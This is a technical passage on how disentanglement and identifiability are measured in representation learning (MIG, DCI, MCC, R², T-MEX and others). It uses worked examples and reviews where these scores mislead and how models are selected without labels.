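The FactorVAE and β-VAE classifiers both detect some cases where the latent variables don't line up with the factors, but miss others. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) credits only the FactorVAE classifier with detecting this. Suppose two independent factors of equal variance are rotated by 45 degrees, as in the two-test model. Fixing either factor halves the variance of both latent variables, so both classifiers perform at chance. But if the rotation is 30 degrees, fixing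 the first factor cuts the variance of one latent variable to a quarter and that of the other to three quarters, and fixing the second factor does the reverse. Both classifiers then reach 100% accuracy, even though each latent variable still mixes the two factors.

The interventional robustness score, from Suter and colleagues, measures how far a latent variable can move when its own factor stays put. As Locatello and colleagues describe it, the analyst fixes the factor, finds the largest shift in the latent variable that changes in the other factors can cause, and averages this over the values of the fixed factor. The score is

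1 − (average largest shift with the factor fixed) / (largest shift with nothing fixed).

Suppose position and size both vary evenly between 0 and 1, and a latent variable equals 0.9 × position + 0.1 × size. With position fixed, changing size can move the latent variable at most 0.05 from its average, compared with 0.5 when nothing is fixed. The score for position is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. The score uses the largest shift, so a single unusual value of size can lower it a lot if that value moves the latent variable far from its average.

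### Scores computed from a table

The other family of scores starts with a table with a row for each factor and a column for each latent variable. Each entry measures how much that variable reveals about that factor, and a formula turns the table into one number.

For the mutual information gap (MIG), Chen, Li and colleagues fill the table with mutual information. For each factor, they subtract the second-largest entry from the largest and divide by the factor's entropy H, which is the most information any variable could have about it:

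MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_first; f_k) − I(z_second; f_k) ] / H(f_k).

Here K is the number of factors, f_k is one of them, and z_first and z_second are the two latent variables with the most information about f_k. The original version uses latent values sampled from the encoder, while Locatello and colleagues use the encoder's means and sort them into 20 bins. The two versions can give different results when some variables have nearly collapsed, because the means of those variables still vary slightly.

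The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score of Kumar and colleagues has the same structure. Each entry measures how well a linear model predicts a factor from one latent variable alone (R² for a continuous factor, classification accuracy for a discrete one). The score is the gap between each factor's two highest entries, averaged over the factors.

DCI, from Eastwood and Williams, produces three numbers. In Locatello and colleagues' version, the analyst trains gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict each factor from all the latent variables. The table entry R_kj is the importance of latent variable j in predicting factor k. To get the disentanglement score, divide each column by its total, which gives the shares P_jk, and compute

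D_j = 1 − H_K(P_j), D = Σ_j ρ_j D_j.

H_K is the entropy with logarithms to base K, so D_j is 1 if variable j matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The weight ρ_j is the column's sum divided by the sum of the whole table. Completeness is calculated the same way along the rows, and informativeness is how accurately the trees predict the factors on new data.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is also an average of column scores. Column j scores 1 − Σ m² / (θ_j²(K − 1)), where θ_j is the column's largest entry and the sum runs over its other entries m.

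Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC, a set of three scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. The first and last use one table of mutual information divided by each factor's entropy. Hsu and colleagues estimate the information from distances between neighbouring points, because estimates from bins depend heavily on how the analyst chooses the bins. They drop inactive latent variables, find the largest entry's share of each column, and rescale the average so that it runs from 0 to 1:

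InfoM = ( average over columns of (largest entry / column total) − 1/K ) / (1 − 1/K).

InfoC applies the same formula to the rows, with the number of latent variables in place of K. InfoE, the third score, measures how simply the latent variables encode each factor. On Shapes3D, an auto-encoder whose latent variables could each take only a few values had an InfoM of 0.99 but an InfoC of 0.53, so nearly every variable followed only one factor, but several variables followed the same one.

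### A worked example

Suppose three latent variables have the following normalized information about two factors:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Size | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The gap is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for position and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for size, so MIG, the average of the two gaps, is 0.60.

For DCI disentanglement, the first column totals 1.10, so z₁ has shares of 0.82 for position and 0.18 for size. The entropy of that split is 0.68 bits, which gives D₁ = 0.32. The same calculation gives D₂ = 0.03 and D₃ = 0.61. The weights are 0.55, 0.125 and 0.325, and the weighted average is 0.38. (Real DCI software would use importances from the trees, so its result could differ.)

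An obvious explanation for the gap between 0.60 and 0.38 is that MIG works by factor and DCI disentanglement works by latent variable. But this accounts for almost none of it, as we can see by applying each formula in both directions:

| Formula | By factor (rows) | By latent variable (columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry minus the second-largest | 0.60 (MIG) | 0.57 |
| One minus entropy | 0.37 (DCI completeness) | 0.38 (DCI disentanglement) |
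| Largest entry's share, rescaled | 0.62 (InfoC) | 0.56 (InfoM) |

The top-right figure uses the same column weights as DCI, and the completeness figure weights each row by its total. Switching between scoring by column and by row changes the result by at most 0.06, while replacing subtraction with entropy lowers it by about 0.2. Even a small second share raises entropy a lot, so a variable with shares of 95% and 5% scores only 0.71. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula squares the smaller entries, which reduces their effect, and gives 0.83 for this table.

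The total amount of information also affects MIG but not DCI disentanglement. Halving every entry would lower MIG to 0.30 but leave DCI disentanglement, which uses only the shares, at 0.38. This is why Eastwood and Williams need to measure informativeness separately. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) point out another limitation of MIG in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*: you can't tell from the gap between the top two entries whether a factor is captured by two latent variables or more.

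### Matching latent variables to factors one to one

Research on identifiability mostly uses the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. The analyst computes the correlation between every factor and every latent variable, pairs each factor with a different latent variable so that the total of the absolute correlations is as large as possible, and reports the average:

MCC = (1/K) Σ_k |corr(f_k, z_π(k))|,

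where π is the best pairing. Choosing the pairs one at a time can miss it. Suppose z₁ has correlations of 0.70 with position and 0.60 with size, and z₂ has 0.65 and 0.10. Taking the largest correlation first pairs z₁ with position and leaves z₂ with size, for an average of 0.40. Pairing them the other way gives 0.625. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

If there are more latent variables than factors, Chen, Deng and colleagues keep only the ones that best match the factors and compute MCC on those.

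R² asks only whether the factors can be predicted from all the latent variables together:

R² = 1 − Var(f − g(z)) / Var(f),

where g is the best regression function. In linear R², g is a weighted sum plus a constant. In the two-test model, suppose an analyst could see the rotated variables w₁ and w₂ exactly. Each has a correlation of 0.707 with each ability, so MCC is 0.707. But adding and subtracting them recovers both abilities, so linear R² is 1. MIG and DCI disentanglement would both be 0.

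Real models can also have a high R² and a low MCC. On three CausalVerse image scenes, a contrastive learning method had an average R² of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.43, while a network trained on the true variables scored 0.99 on both. The theory behind the contrastive method guarantees recovery of blocks of variables rather than single ones, so the low MCC doesn't contradict it.

### Which changes each score allows

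Identifiability theorems guarantee recovery of the factors only up to certain changes, and a score should be unaffected by exactly those changes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish three classes of change. The first is reordering and rescaling, to which they assign MCC with ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The second is any invertible linear mixture, to which they assign linear R². The third is reordering plus an invertible function of each variable. MCC with Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, suits this third class.

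For example, if a latent variable equals the cube of a normally distributed factor, its Pearson correlation with the factor is 0.77 and its Spearman correlation is 1. The theorem for iVAE with changing means and variances guarantees recovery up to scale and shift, so Pearson is the right choice for it. Pearson is too strict for a theorem that guarantees recovery only up to an invertible function.

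The table below shows whether each score stays at its maximum when perfectly recovered factors are changed. Bending means applying to each variable a function that always rises or always falls. All the scores stay at their maximum when variables are reordered, rescaled, shifted or flipped in sign.

| Score | Bending each variable | Storing a factor twice | Mixing factors linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
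| β-VAE and FactorVAE classifiers | yes | yes | for some mixtures |
| Interventional robustness score | yes | yes | no |
| MIG, InfoC | yes | no | no |
| SAP (continuous factors) | no | no | no |
| DCI disentanglement with trees, InfoM | yes | yes | no |
| MCC, Pearson | no | yes | no |
| MCC, Spearman | yes | yes | no |
| Linear R² | no | yes | yes |

These results follow from the definitions and assume perfect estimates. They don't cover every practical problem with the scores, such as correlated factors or small samples.

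### Ease of use and size of the code

With a powerful enough predictor, a copy of the picture would have high informativeness, because the picture determines the factors. So would the shuffled version of the test-score model. Eastwood and colleagues therefore extended DCI to DCI-ES, which also measures how easy the representation is to use and how large it is. Two models with equal informativeness can then score differently if one needs a much larger predictor or many more latent variables.

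### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. None used MIG, and several used no standard score.

Newer work in that field follows the same practice. Sandilya and colleagues report MCC and R² on CausalVerse, with an MCC of 0.700 and an R² of 0.999 for one of their methods on videos of falling objects. Their theorem allows any invertible function of each variable, and their R² uses nonlinear regression, but their MCC uses Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relationships. Some of the shortfall in MCC could therefore come from nonlinear distortion of individual variables rather than mixing between them. Computing MCC with Spearman correlation would help to distinguish the two. *Unsupervised Causal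 Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports R², DCI and several versions of MCC, which use Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and a more general measure of dependence.

MIG and DCI are still used elsewhere. *GDLAM* (2026), on robot learning, uses both to compare latent variables with seven components of a robot's action, six for the movement of its hand and one for the gripper. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025), on tabular data, reports MIG, DCI, SAP and a matched correlation. It describes DCI disentanglement as how concentrated each factor is in a single latent variable, which Eastwood and Williams call completeness. It describes SAP as comparing the best single variable with all of them together, whereas the original definition compares it with the second best. The code may still follow the original definitions, but readers can't assume that scores with the same name measure the same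 thing.

Two papers can report very different results for the same method, even when they use the same metric and data. On CausalVerse's Robotics Study videos, Chen, Deng and colleagues report an MCC of 0.19 and an R² of 0.62 for iVAE, while Sandilya and colleagues report an MCC of 0.68 and an R² of 1.00. The two groups trained iVAE in different pipelines, so a published score reflects the whole set-up as much as the method.

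## When do those scores mislead?

When two groups report different scores for the same method, the cause can be either the models or the scoring. To test the scoring alone, Joshi and colleagues trained no models. They drew the true factors from a known distribution and calculated the latent variables from them with formulas. Since they knew exactly what each latent variable contained, any wrong score had to come from the scoring method.

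Their tests focus most on MCC because it was the most common score in the papers they reviewed. It appeared in 61% of the papers on nonlinear ICA and 29% of those on causal representation learning, which studies factors that influence one another.

### Circuits and encoders

Whether a score is right depends on how the true factors relate to each other and on how the encoder arranges them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the first point with an electrical circuit whose recorded factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Temperature fixes the resistance through R = R₀(1 + αT), and current and resistance together fix the voltage through V = IR. So only two of these factors, such as T and I, can vary freely. Those two might be independent, or they might be correlated, for instance if an operator uses larger currents on cold days.

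The table shows the main ways of arranging T and I in the latent variables:

| Encoder | Example of its latent variables |
|---|---|
| Copies each factor | 2T, −I |
| Bends each factor | T³, tanh(I) |
| Mixes the factors | T + 0.5I, 0.5T + I |
| Drops a factor | T |
| Repeats the factors | 1.3T, −0.7I, 0.9T, −1.5I |
| Adds nonlinear mixtures | tanh(T), I³, T × I |
| Mixes them into too many variables | four different weighted sums of T and I |
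| Spreads each factor out | sin T, cos T, sin I, cos I |
| Null encoder | random numbers |

Joshi and colleagues then checked whether each score has four properties that a good score should have:

| Score | Ignores correlation between factors | Falls only if independent information is missing | Ignores extra latent variables | Near zero for a null encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
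| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

MCC, R² and DCI have been considered reliable when the factors are independent and there is one latent variable for each. But *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) shows problems even in that case. In one example with 11 factors, each latent variable has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. DCI disentanglement is only 0.6, because the many small shares add a lot of entropy, which lowers the score. The paper also constructs three latent variables that each mix three factors in nearly equal parts, such as 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃, and still get a perfect score from the FactorVAE classifier.

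They concluded that only MIG passed their checks, but their argument assumes that mutual information is known exactly. Joshi and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, and in their tests MIG was only about 0.8 for a perfect encoder with five or more independent factors.

### Correlated factors

Suppose arithmetic and reading ability have a correlation of ρ, and the encoder returns z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The covariance of z₁ with the first latent variable is 1 + ερ, and the variance of that latent variable is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The second pair gives the same values, so

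MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 when the abilities are independent, 0.94 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The encoder is the same in all three cases, and each latent variable still mixes both abilities. MCC rises because the abilities become more strongly correlated, so a mixture of them more closely resembles either one. MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, and its lowest value is 0.87, at ρ = −0.5.

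Correlation can also lower MCC. In the rotated two-test model, MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 because one latent variable is a difference between the abilities, so the part they share cancels out. Most mixtures don't cancel the shared part so exactly. In experiments with random mixtures, MCC rose with ρ towards the score of a perfect encoder, and the bias grew with the number of factors.

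DCI disentanglement separated the mixed encoder from the perfect one. But with ten factors it fell to almost zero for even moderate mixing, so it barely distinguished a mildly entangled encoder from a useless one. MIG instead scored a perfect encoder too low, at about 0.2, when the factors were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.99). The latent variable that copies one factor then also carries a lot of information about the others, which narrows the gap between the best and second-best variable.

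R² was the stable score, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But it is stable only because linear mixing doesn't affect it, so it can't be used to tell whether each latent variable follows one factor.

Exact dependence between factors causes another error. If an encoder copies all four circuit factors perfectly, its latent variable for temperature also predicts resistance. A predictor that can fit curves may then split the importance between the latent variables for temperature and resistance, which lowers DCI disentanglement below 1. In the tests, this drop shrank as the number of factors rose from 5 to 20 but did not disappear, and larger samples did not remove it.

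### Missing factors

For the second property, Joshi and colleagues used ten factors and an encoder that copied some of them and ignored the rest. MCC was 1.0 no matter how many factors the encoder copied, even when it copied only one.

This happened because their version of MCC averages only over the pairs it forms. With one latent variable there is one pair, and its correlation is perfect. If the average ran over all ten factors and counted each unpaired factor as zero, MCC would be 0.1. To interpret the MCC of a model with fewer latent variables than factors, a reader therefore needs to know which average the software takes.

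When the factors were independent, average R² correctly came out at about the share of factors kept. When factors are correlated, it is too high, because a predictor can partly recover a missing factor from the ones that remain. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9 and the encoder keeps only one, R² is 1 for the kept factor and 0.81 for the missing one, for an average of 0.905.

But an encoder can leave out a factor without losing information. One that returns only temperature and current loses nothing about the circuit, since those two determine resistance and voltage. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 after the encoder dropped it. When a factor depended on two others together, as voltage does, the scores fell even though no information was lost, because the predictor failed to learn the relationship. MCC would be 1 for an encoder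 that returned temperature and current, which is reasonable, but it would also be 1 for an encoder that returned temperature and resistance, which leaves out the current.

The results for DCI disentanglement are less clear. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the score is 1 for an encoder that keeps only some of several independent factors, because a factor that no latent variable predicts gets no importance and drops out of the average. In their experiment, however, the score declined steadily. This may be because common software for tree predictors rescales the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even one it can't predict. This gives the latent variables meaningless importance for the missing factors, which lowers the score.

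Sepliarskaia and colleagues found a related problem in a case with two factors. The first latent variable had an importance of 1 for the first factor, while the second had importances of only 0.01 and 0.09 for the two factors. The encoder had captured almost nothing about the second factor, but DCI disentanglement was still 0.957 because the nearly empty latent variable had so little weight in the average. Reporting informativeness alongside disentanglement would show that the second factor was poorly captured.

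### Extra latent variables

People often give a model many more latent variables than the number of factors they expect. Joshi and colleagues tested this with five independent factors and 1,000 samples.

DCI disentanglement can rise when an encoder has more latent variables, even if the added ones are just as mixed as the rest. For an encoder whose latent variables were all random weighted sums of the factors, the score was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latent variables as factors, and about 0.80 with ten times as many. A likely reason is that among 50 random mixtures of five factors, a few happen to put most of their weight on one factor. The predictor can rely on those few, and the score ignores variables that the predictor doesn't use. A high score can therefore describe only a few latent variables while most of the representation is entangled.

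MCC had the opposite problem. When the encoder spread each factor over its own group of latent variables, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. The score fell because MCC matches each factor with only one latent variable. For example, an angle distributed evenly over the full circle has a correlation of 0.78 with its sine and zero with its cosine, yet the sine and cosine together determine it exactly.

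In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues tested a representation that stored each of four angles as a sine and a cosine. It scored 0.0 on MIG and 1.0 on random-forest DCI disentanglement. The scores differ because only MIG requires compactness, meaning that a single latent variable captures each factor.

In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, R² stayed stable when the extra latent variables were copies of the factors, but collapsed when they were nonlinear functions of several factors at once, such as T × I. These results support the paper's summary table, which lists R² as not robust to extra latent variables. The paper's overview figure seems to contradict the table, since it presents R² as robust to them.

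Extra variables can't remove information that the others hold, so this collapse must come from the regression, which had to find the factors among many misleading inputs with only 1,000 samples. R² also needed about 500 samples to stabilize when the encoder only applied a nonlinear function to each factor. R² is therefore robust to extra variables only when the regression is easy. The only kind of extra variable that left every score unchanged was a rescaled copy of a single factor.

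### Scores that chance alone produces

A null encoder should score about zero, but it can get a high MCC by chance because MCC uses the best match from many candidates.

We can estimate how good in three steps. First, if a latent variable is unrelated to a factor, their correlation in a sample of n points is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Second, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among m such variables, we expect about one to exceed t when m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln m). Third, multiplying by the standard deviation gives the typical size of the largest correlation:

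chance floor ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

If there are many more latent variables than factors, nearly every factor can match a different latent variable by chance, so the average is about this large regardless of the number of factors. With 64 latent variables and 500 samples, the floor is 0.13. The same estimate applies to Spearman correlation.

Yet Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for a null encoder with half as many latent variables as samples. They list a floor of 0.48 next to it, which matches the formula only for 10 latent variables and 20 samples. Much of the difference between 0.13 and 0.83 therefore comes from using 20 samples instead of 500.

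The sample size doesn't explain the gap between 0.48 and 0.83, though. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to a loose approximation and to heavier tails in small samples, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and for normal data its tails are lighter than those of the normal approximation. With 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.43, and MCC can't average more than that. With ten latent variables and ten factors, you would get near 0.83 if you had only about four samples, which could happen if, for instance, the software computed the score on a held-out fifth of the data.

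Running a null encoder through the same software, with the same numbers of samples, latent variables and factors, is safer than trusting the formula. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting its score as a baseline next to every other score.

They also advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one latent variable for every ten samples. This rule is convenient but crude, because the floor depends on more than the ratio of m to n. At that ratio, the formula gives a floor of 0.21 for 10 latent variables, 0.13 for 50 and 0.04 for 1,000.

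A larger sample doesn't fix every score. Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced eight perfectly copied factors with noise and scored the results on 20,000 samples. Once only noise was left, DCI disentanglement was still above 0.3 when computed with lasso regression, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

Noise can score this high because the score depends only on each factor's share of the importance. A latent variable with equal weights on four of the eight factors and zero on the others scores 1 − log 4 / log 8 = 0.33, no matter how tiny the weights are. Joshi and colleagues found that R² avoided this problem because they measured it on data the regression hadn't seen, where a null encoder gets about zero.

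### Testing each pair

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, replace correlations with statistical tests. The practitioner first states which factors each latent variable should depend on. A test then checks, for each pair of latent variable and factor, whether the two are still related when all the other factors are held fixed. The score, T-MEX, is the number of pairs whose test result differs from the expected one, so lower is better.

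For the mixed encoder in the example of correlated abilities, the test would ask whether z₁ + 0.5z₂ still changes with reading ability among students with the same arithmetic ability. It does for any correlation short of 1 or −1, so with enough data the test finds the mixing. (Yao and colleagues write that MCC would be 1 for a linear mixture like this one, but the formula above gives 1 only in the limit.)

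Even a perfect encoder won't always score zero, because tests make errors. Let α be the rate of false alarms and β the chance of detecting a relationship that exists. If the latent variables match the practitioner's statement, the expected score is at most

α × (pairs that should be unrelated) + (1 − β) × (pairs that should be related).

With one latent variable, three factors, α = 0.05 and a test that never misses, this is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

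In a simulation, one latent variable was meant to capture only Z₁, a hidden factor that distorted the apparent effect of one observed variable on another. The simulation also had two further hidden factors that depended on each other and on Z₁. Yao and colleagues compared three models on 50 simulated data sets:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
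| B: poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C: model A with Z₂ and Z₃ mixed in | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

Measuring contamination with R² would make C look cleaner than A, because C's latent variable predicts Z₂ and Z₃ less well. T-MEX gives the correct order. Its score also tracked the error in the estimated effect when each latent variable was used to correct for Z₁.

The high R² values for A come from the relations between the factors. Suppose Z₂ = Z₁ + e, where Z₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.25. A latent variable that contains only Z₁ then predicts Z₂ with an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8.

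Yao and colleagues also scored 2,400 models of ant videos from a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. A model's output for grooming should depend on whether the ants groom, but not on the exposure once the grooming is known. Among models with an accuracy above 80%, those with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect of the exposure than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). This evidence comes from a single experiment, but it does connect the score to error in the effect that the experiment was designed to measure.

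T-MEX also has weaknesses. In the circuit, temperature can't vary once resistance is fixed, so the test can't find a relationship between temperature and even a latent variable that copies it perfectly. With small samples, a test can miss contamination, and with large ones it can detect traces too small to matter. Yao and colleagues accept that the result depends on which test the practitioner chooses. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX handled correlated factors well but failed the checks for missing factors and extra latent variables, and it returned no value on the smallest samples.

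### What the hand-built encoders leave out

Tests on hand-built encoders show that a score can fail, but not how often it fails for trained models. Training might rarely produce random linear mixtures, or it might produce problems that nobody thought to build. Joshi and colleagues leave a systematic study of trained encoders to others. They tested at most 20 factors and 200 latent variables, and considered only linear relationships between correlated factors. They also left out discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites.

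For variational auto-encoders, the biggest omission is that the encoder is random, so the analyst can score either its mean or a sample from it. In the test-score model, the posterior mean has a correlation of 0.8 with ability, while a sample from the same posterior has a correlation of only 0.64.

The hand-built encoders also took the true factors as input, so a perfect score was always possible. A real encoder gets only x, which may not contain enough information to recover the factors exactly.

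### The highest score the data allow

With simulated data, we can use the true posterior to calculate the best score the data allow. The null encoder gives the score expected by chance.

*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which the best possible score is easy to calculate. Each data point is the sum x = z + w of two independent standard normal factors. The posterior of z is N(x/2, 1/2), so the best estimate of z is x/2. This estimate has a covariance of 0.5 with z and a standard deviation of 0.707, so its correlation with z is 0.707 and its R² is 0.5. An analyst who got these scores from a trained model might suspect that it had mixed two factors, as the rotated two-test model does, even though it had done as well as possible.

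No function of x can have a higher Pearson correlation with z, or a higher R², than the true posterior mean. Its scores are therefore upper limits for MCC and R² if the encoder receives only x. If the posterior has no formula, the analyst can estimate its mean by averaging many draws of z from the true prior, each weighted by the true p(x|z). For DCI and MIG, the true posterior gives a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit.

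An MCC below 1 doesn't always mean that a model is entangled, because the ceiling can be below 1. In the two-test example, the true model isn't entangled, but its posterior means for the two abilities have an MCC of only 0.8. A rotated model that makes equally good inferences about its own latent variables is entangled, and its MCC is 0.57.

Slavutsky and colleagues measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. Their method separates factors shared by all experimental conditions from factors specific to one condition. Its divergence for z was 0.17, compared with 1.77 for the next best method.

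The figures for w were much worse, at 10.10 for the paper's method and at least 12.88 for the others. Here the encoder also sees a label that gives the sign of w, so the true posterior puts no probability on the wrong side of zero. A normal distribution always puts some there, so the exact divergence is infinite. The reported figures must therefore depend on how the software approximated the divergence, and no method in the comparison could have reached zero.

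A known ceiling on accuracy can also expose a score that is too good. In another simulation by Slavutsky and colleagues, points lie on a rolled-up sheet, and each has one of two labels, 30% of which are wrong at random. A classifier that can't see the recorded labels should therefore be right at most 70% of the time. They trained classifiers on each model's reconstructions of the points and reported how far the classifiers' accuracy was from 70%. Their own method was 1.14 percentage points away. One competitor was exactly 30 percentage points away in every run, which fits a classifier that is always right. That could happen only if the model had copied the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, into its reconstructions.

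## How can models be compared when the true factors are unknown?

Every recovery score compares the latent variables with recorded factors, which most real datasets lack. A biologist who trains 100 variational auto-encoders on unlabelled microscope images can compute each model's ELBO, but not its MIG or MCC. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, including the training measures, agreement between runs, a small set of labels, labels generated by another AI model, and indices computed from the decoder. They test a substitute on data with known factors by checking whether the models that do well on it also do well on the recovery scores.

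### How much of a score is luck

Locatello and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2020, extending their earlier study to more than 14,000 models. They trained six methods on eight data sets, with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so if two runs differ only in their seeds, any difference in their results is due to chance.

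All six methods start from the ELBO. β-VAE puts extra weight on the rate, and AnnealedVAE lets the rate rise slowly towards a target. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize dependence between the latent variables, while the two versions of DIP-VAE push the variables' covariance matrix towards the identity. The regularization strength is the weight of the penalty or, for AnnealedVAE, the target. The data sets were dSprites and its three harder versions, Shapes3D, MPI3D, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). Every model had the same architecture and ten latent variables, and training used no labels.

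Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's recovery scores from its set-up. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, so a model with a poor strength often scored higher than one with a good strength because of its seed.

These averages seem to describe the smaller 2019 study. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) also gives 37% for that study. Averaging the detailed 2020 results over the original seven data sets and six scores gives 37% and 59%. Over all eight data sets and seven scores, the averages are 43% and 64%, which leaves 36% to the seed. The share also varies a lot. For MIG, method and strength together explained 89% of the variance on SmallNORB but only 29% on Noisy-dSprites.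 Someone who has chosen a good method and strength therefore still has to choose between individual runs.

### Choosing by the ELBO and other training measures

Locatello and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the recovery scores and four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the rate, the ELBO and the total correlation. Total correlation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the latent variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that using these quantities to choose models is unlikely to work. The impossibility theorem gives a reason to expect the ELBO to fail, since a model and its scrambled rival have the same ELBO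 when their encoders are exact.

Total correlation may not be a better guide, even though several methods try to make the latent variables independent. These methods mostly act on values sampled from the encoder, while people normally use the encoder's means. In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularization lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means.

Noise can hide the dependence between the means of latent variables. Suppose the means of two latent variables each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each. The sampled values then have a correlation of only 0.009, so a penalty on their dependence has almost no effect.

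Another option is to tune a method on labelled data, such as dSprites, and use the best setting on new data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues picked the setting that scored best for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model at another seed. When the data set and recovery score stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well in 81.9% of trials. This fell to 59.6% on a different data set, and to 52.7%, barely above chance, when both the data set and the score changed. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. Even a setting that transfers doesn't help to tell a good seed from a bad one.

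### Recovery scores that disagree

Anyone testing a substitute must also choose a recovery score for it to match. In the 2020 study, most of the scores ranked models similarly on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, but their rankings agreed only mildly on the other data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE classifiers agreed well with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. Modularity and the interventional robustness score often disagreed with the rest.

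Locatello and colleagues compared two models trained on Shapes3D, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I. When they varied one latent variable at a time and looked at the decoded pictures, the two models seemed about equally disentangled. But the FactorVAE had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), while the DIP-VAE-I had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). This could happen if the DIP-VAE-I stored some factors in two latent variables each, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

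To find the source of these differences, they separated the table of factors and latent variables from the formula that turns it into a score. When applied to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness ranked models almost identically, while DCI disentanglement agreed less with the other three. Rankings also changed when they kept the formula but filled the table differently. For one model, tree importances suggested that object colour and size were the most entangled factors, while mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour. They recommend using the DCI formula with both kinds of table.

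### Learning from fewer examples

People often hope that a model trained on disentangled latent variables will need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest such task, predicting the true factors from the encoder's means. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000.

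Higher recovery scores did not reliably go with greater efficiency, except for DCI disentanglement and MIG on Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D, when the later model used trees. Higher scores went with higher accuracy on the dSprites data sets and partly on Shapes3D, but the link was weaker or absent elsewhere. The scores may also partly measure how much information the latent variables hold, and more information would raise accuracy whether or not the variables were disentangled.

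The efficiency ratio is also flawed because a model with nearly useless latent variables can get a perfect ratio of 1. For example, the model might allow 20% accuracy with 100 examples and still 20% with 10,000. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient on Scream-dSprites for this reason.

Locatello and colleagues advise interpreting the negative result with care, because their methods did not reliably produce disentangled models. All the data were images with a few independent factors, and the task of predicting every factor may benefit little from having them in separate variables.

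### Agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed choosing models by how well they agree with other runs. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings and many seeds for each setting.
2. For each model, pick a number of other models with the same setting but different seeds.
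3. Score how closely the model's latent variables match those of each partner, one to one.
4. Take the median of these scores.

Rolínek and colleagues found that ordinary encoders bias training toward some axes over others. If those axes align with the true factors, every successful run should learn the same latent variables, apart from their order and sign. Failed runs can be wrong in many ways, so they should differ from one another.

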